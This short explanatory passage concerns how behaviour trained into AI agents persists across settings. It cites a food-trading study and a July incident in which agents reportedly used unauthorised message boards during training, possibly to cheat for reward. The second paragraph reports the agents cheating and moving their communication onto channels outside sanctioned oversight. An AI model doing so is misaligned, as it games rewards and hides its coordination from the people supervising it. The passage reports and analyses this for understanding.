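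Behavior trained into a model's weights can persist in new settings, even against instructions. Hsing and colleagues put their trained model in a different game, in which agents must trade food to survive, and told it to exploit others. When all the agents were trained, they completed a trade in 91.5% of encounters, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents with the same instructions. A harmful habit might persist just as this cooperative one did, and Vaid cites earlier studies in which cheating learned in training spread to unrelated tasks.

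The July incident may have involved both kinds. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cheating with the help of those boards earned reward, training could have made the agents more likely to look for message boards. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One way to find out would be to give the main model a new task with no messages from other agents and see whether it searched for some. The investigators had no access to that model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers no longer had access either.
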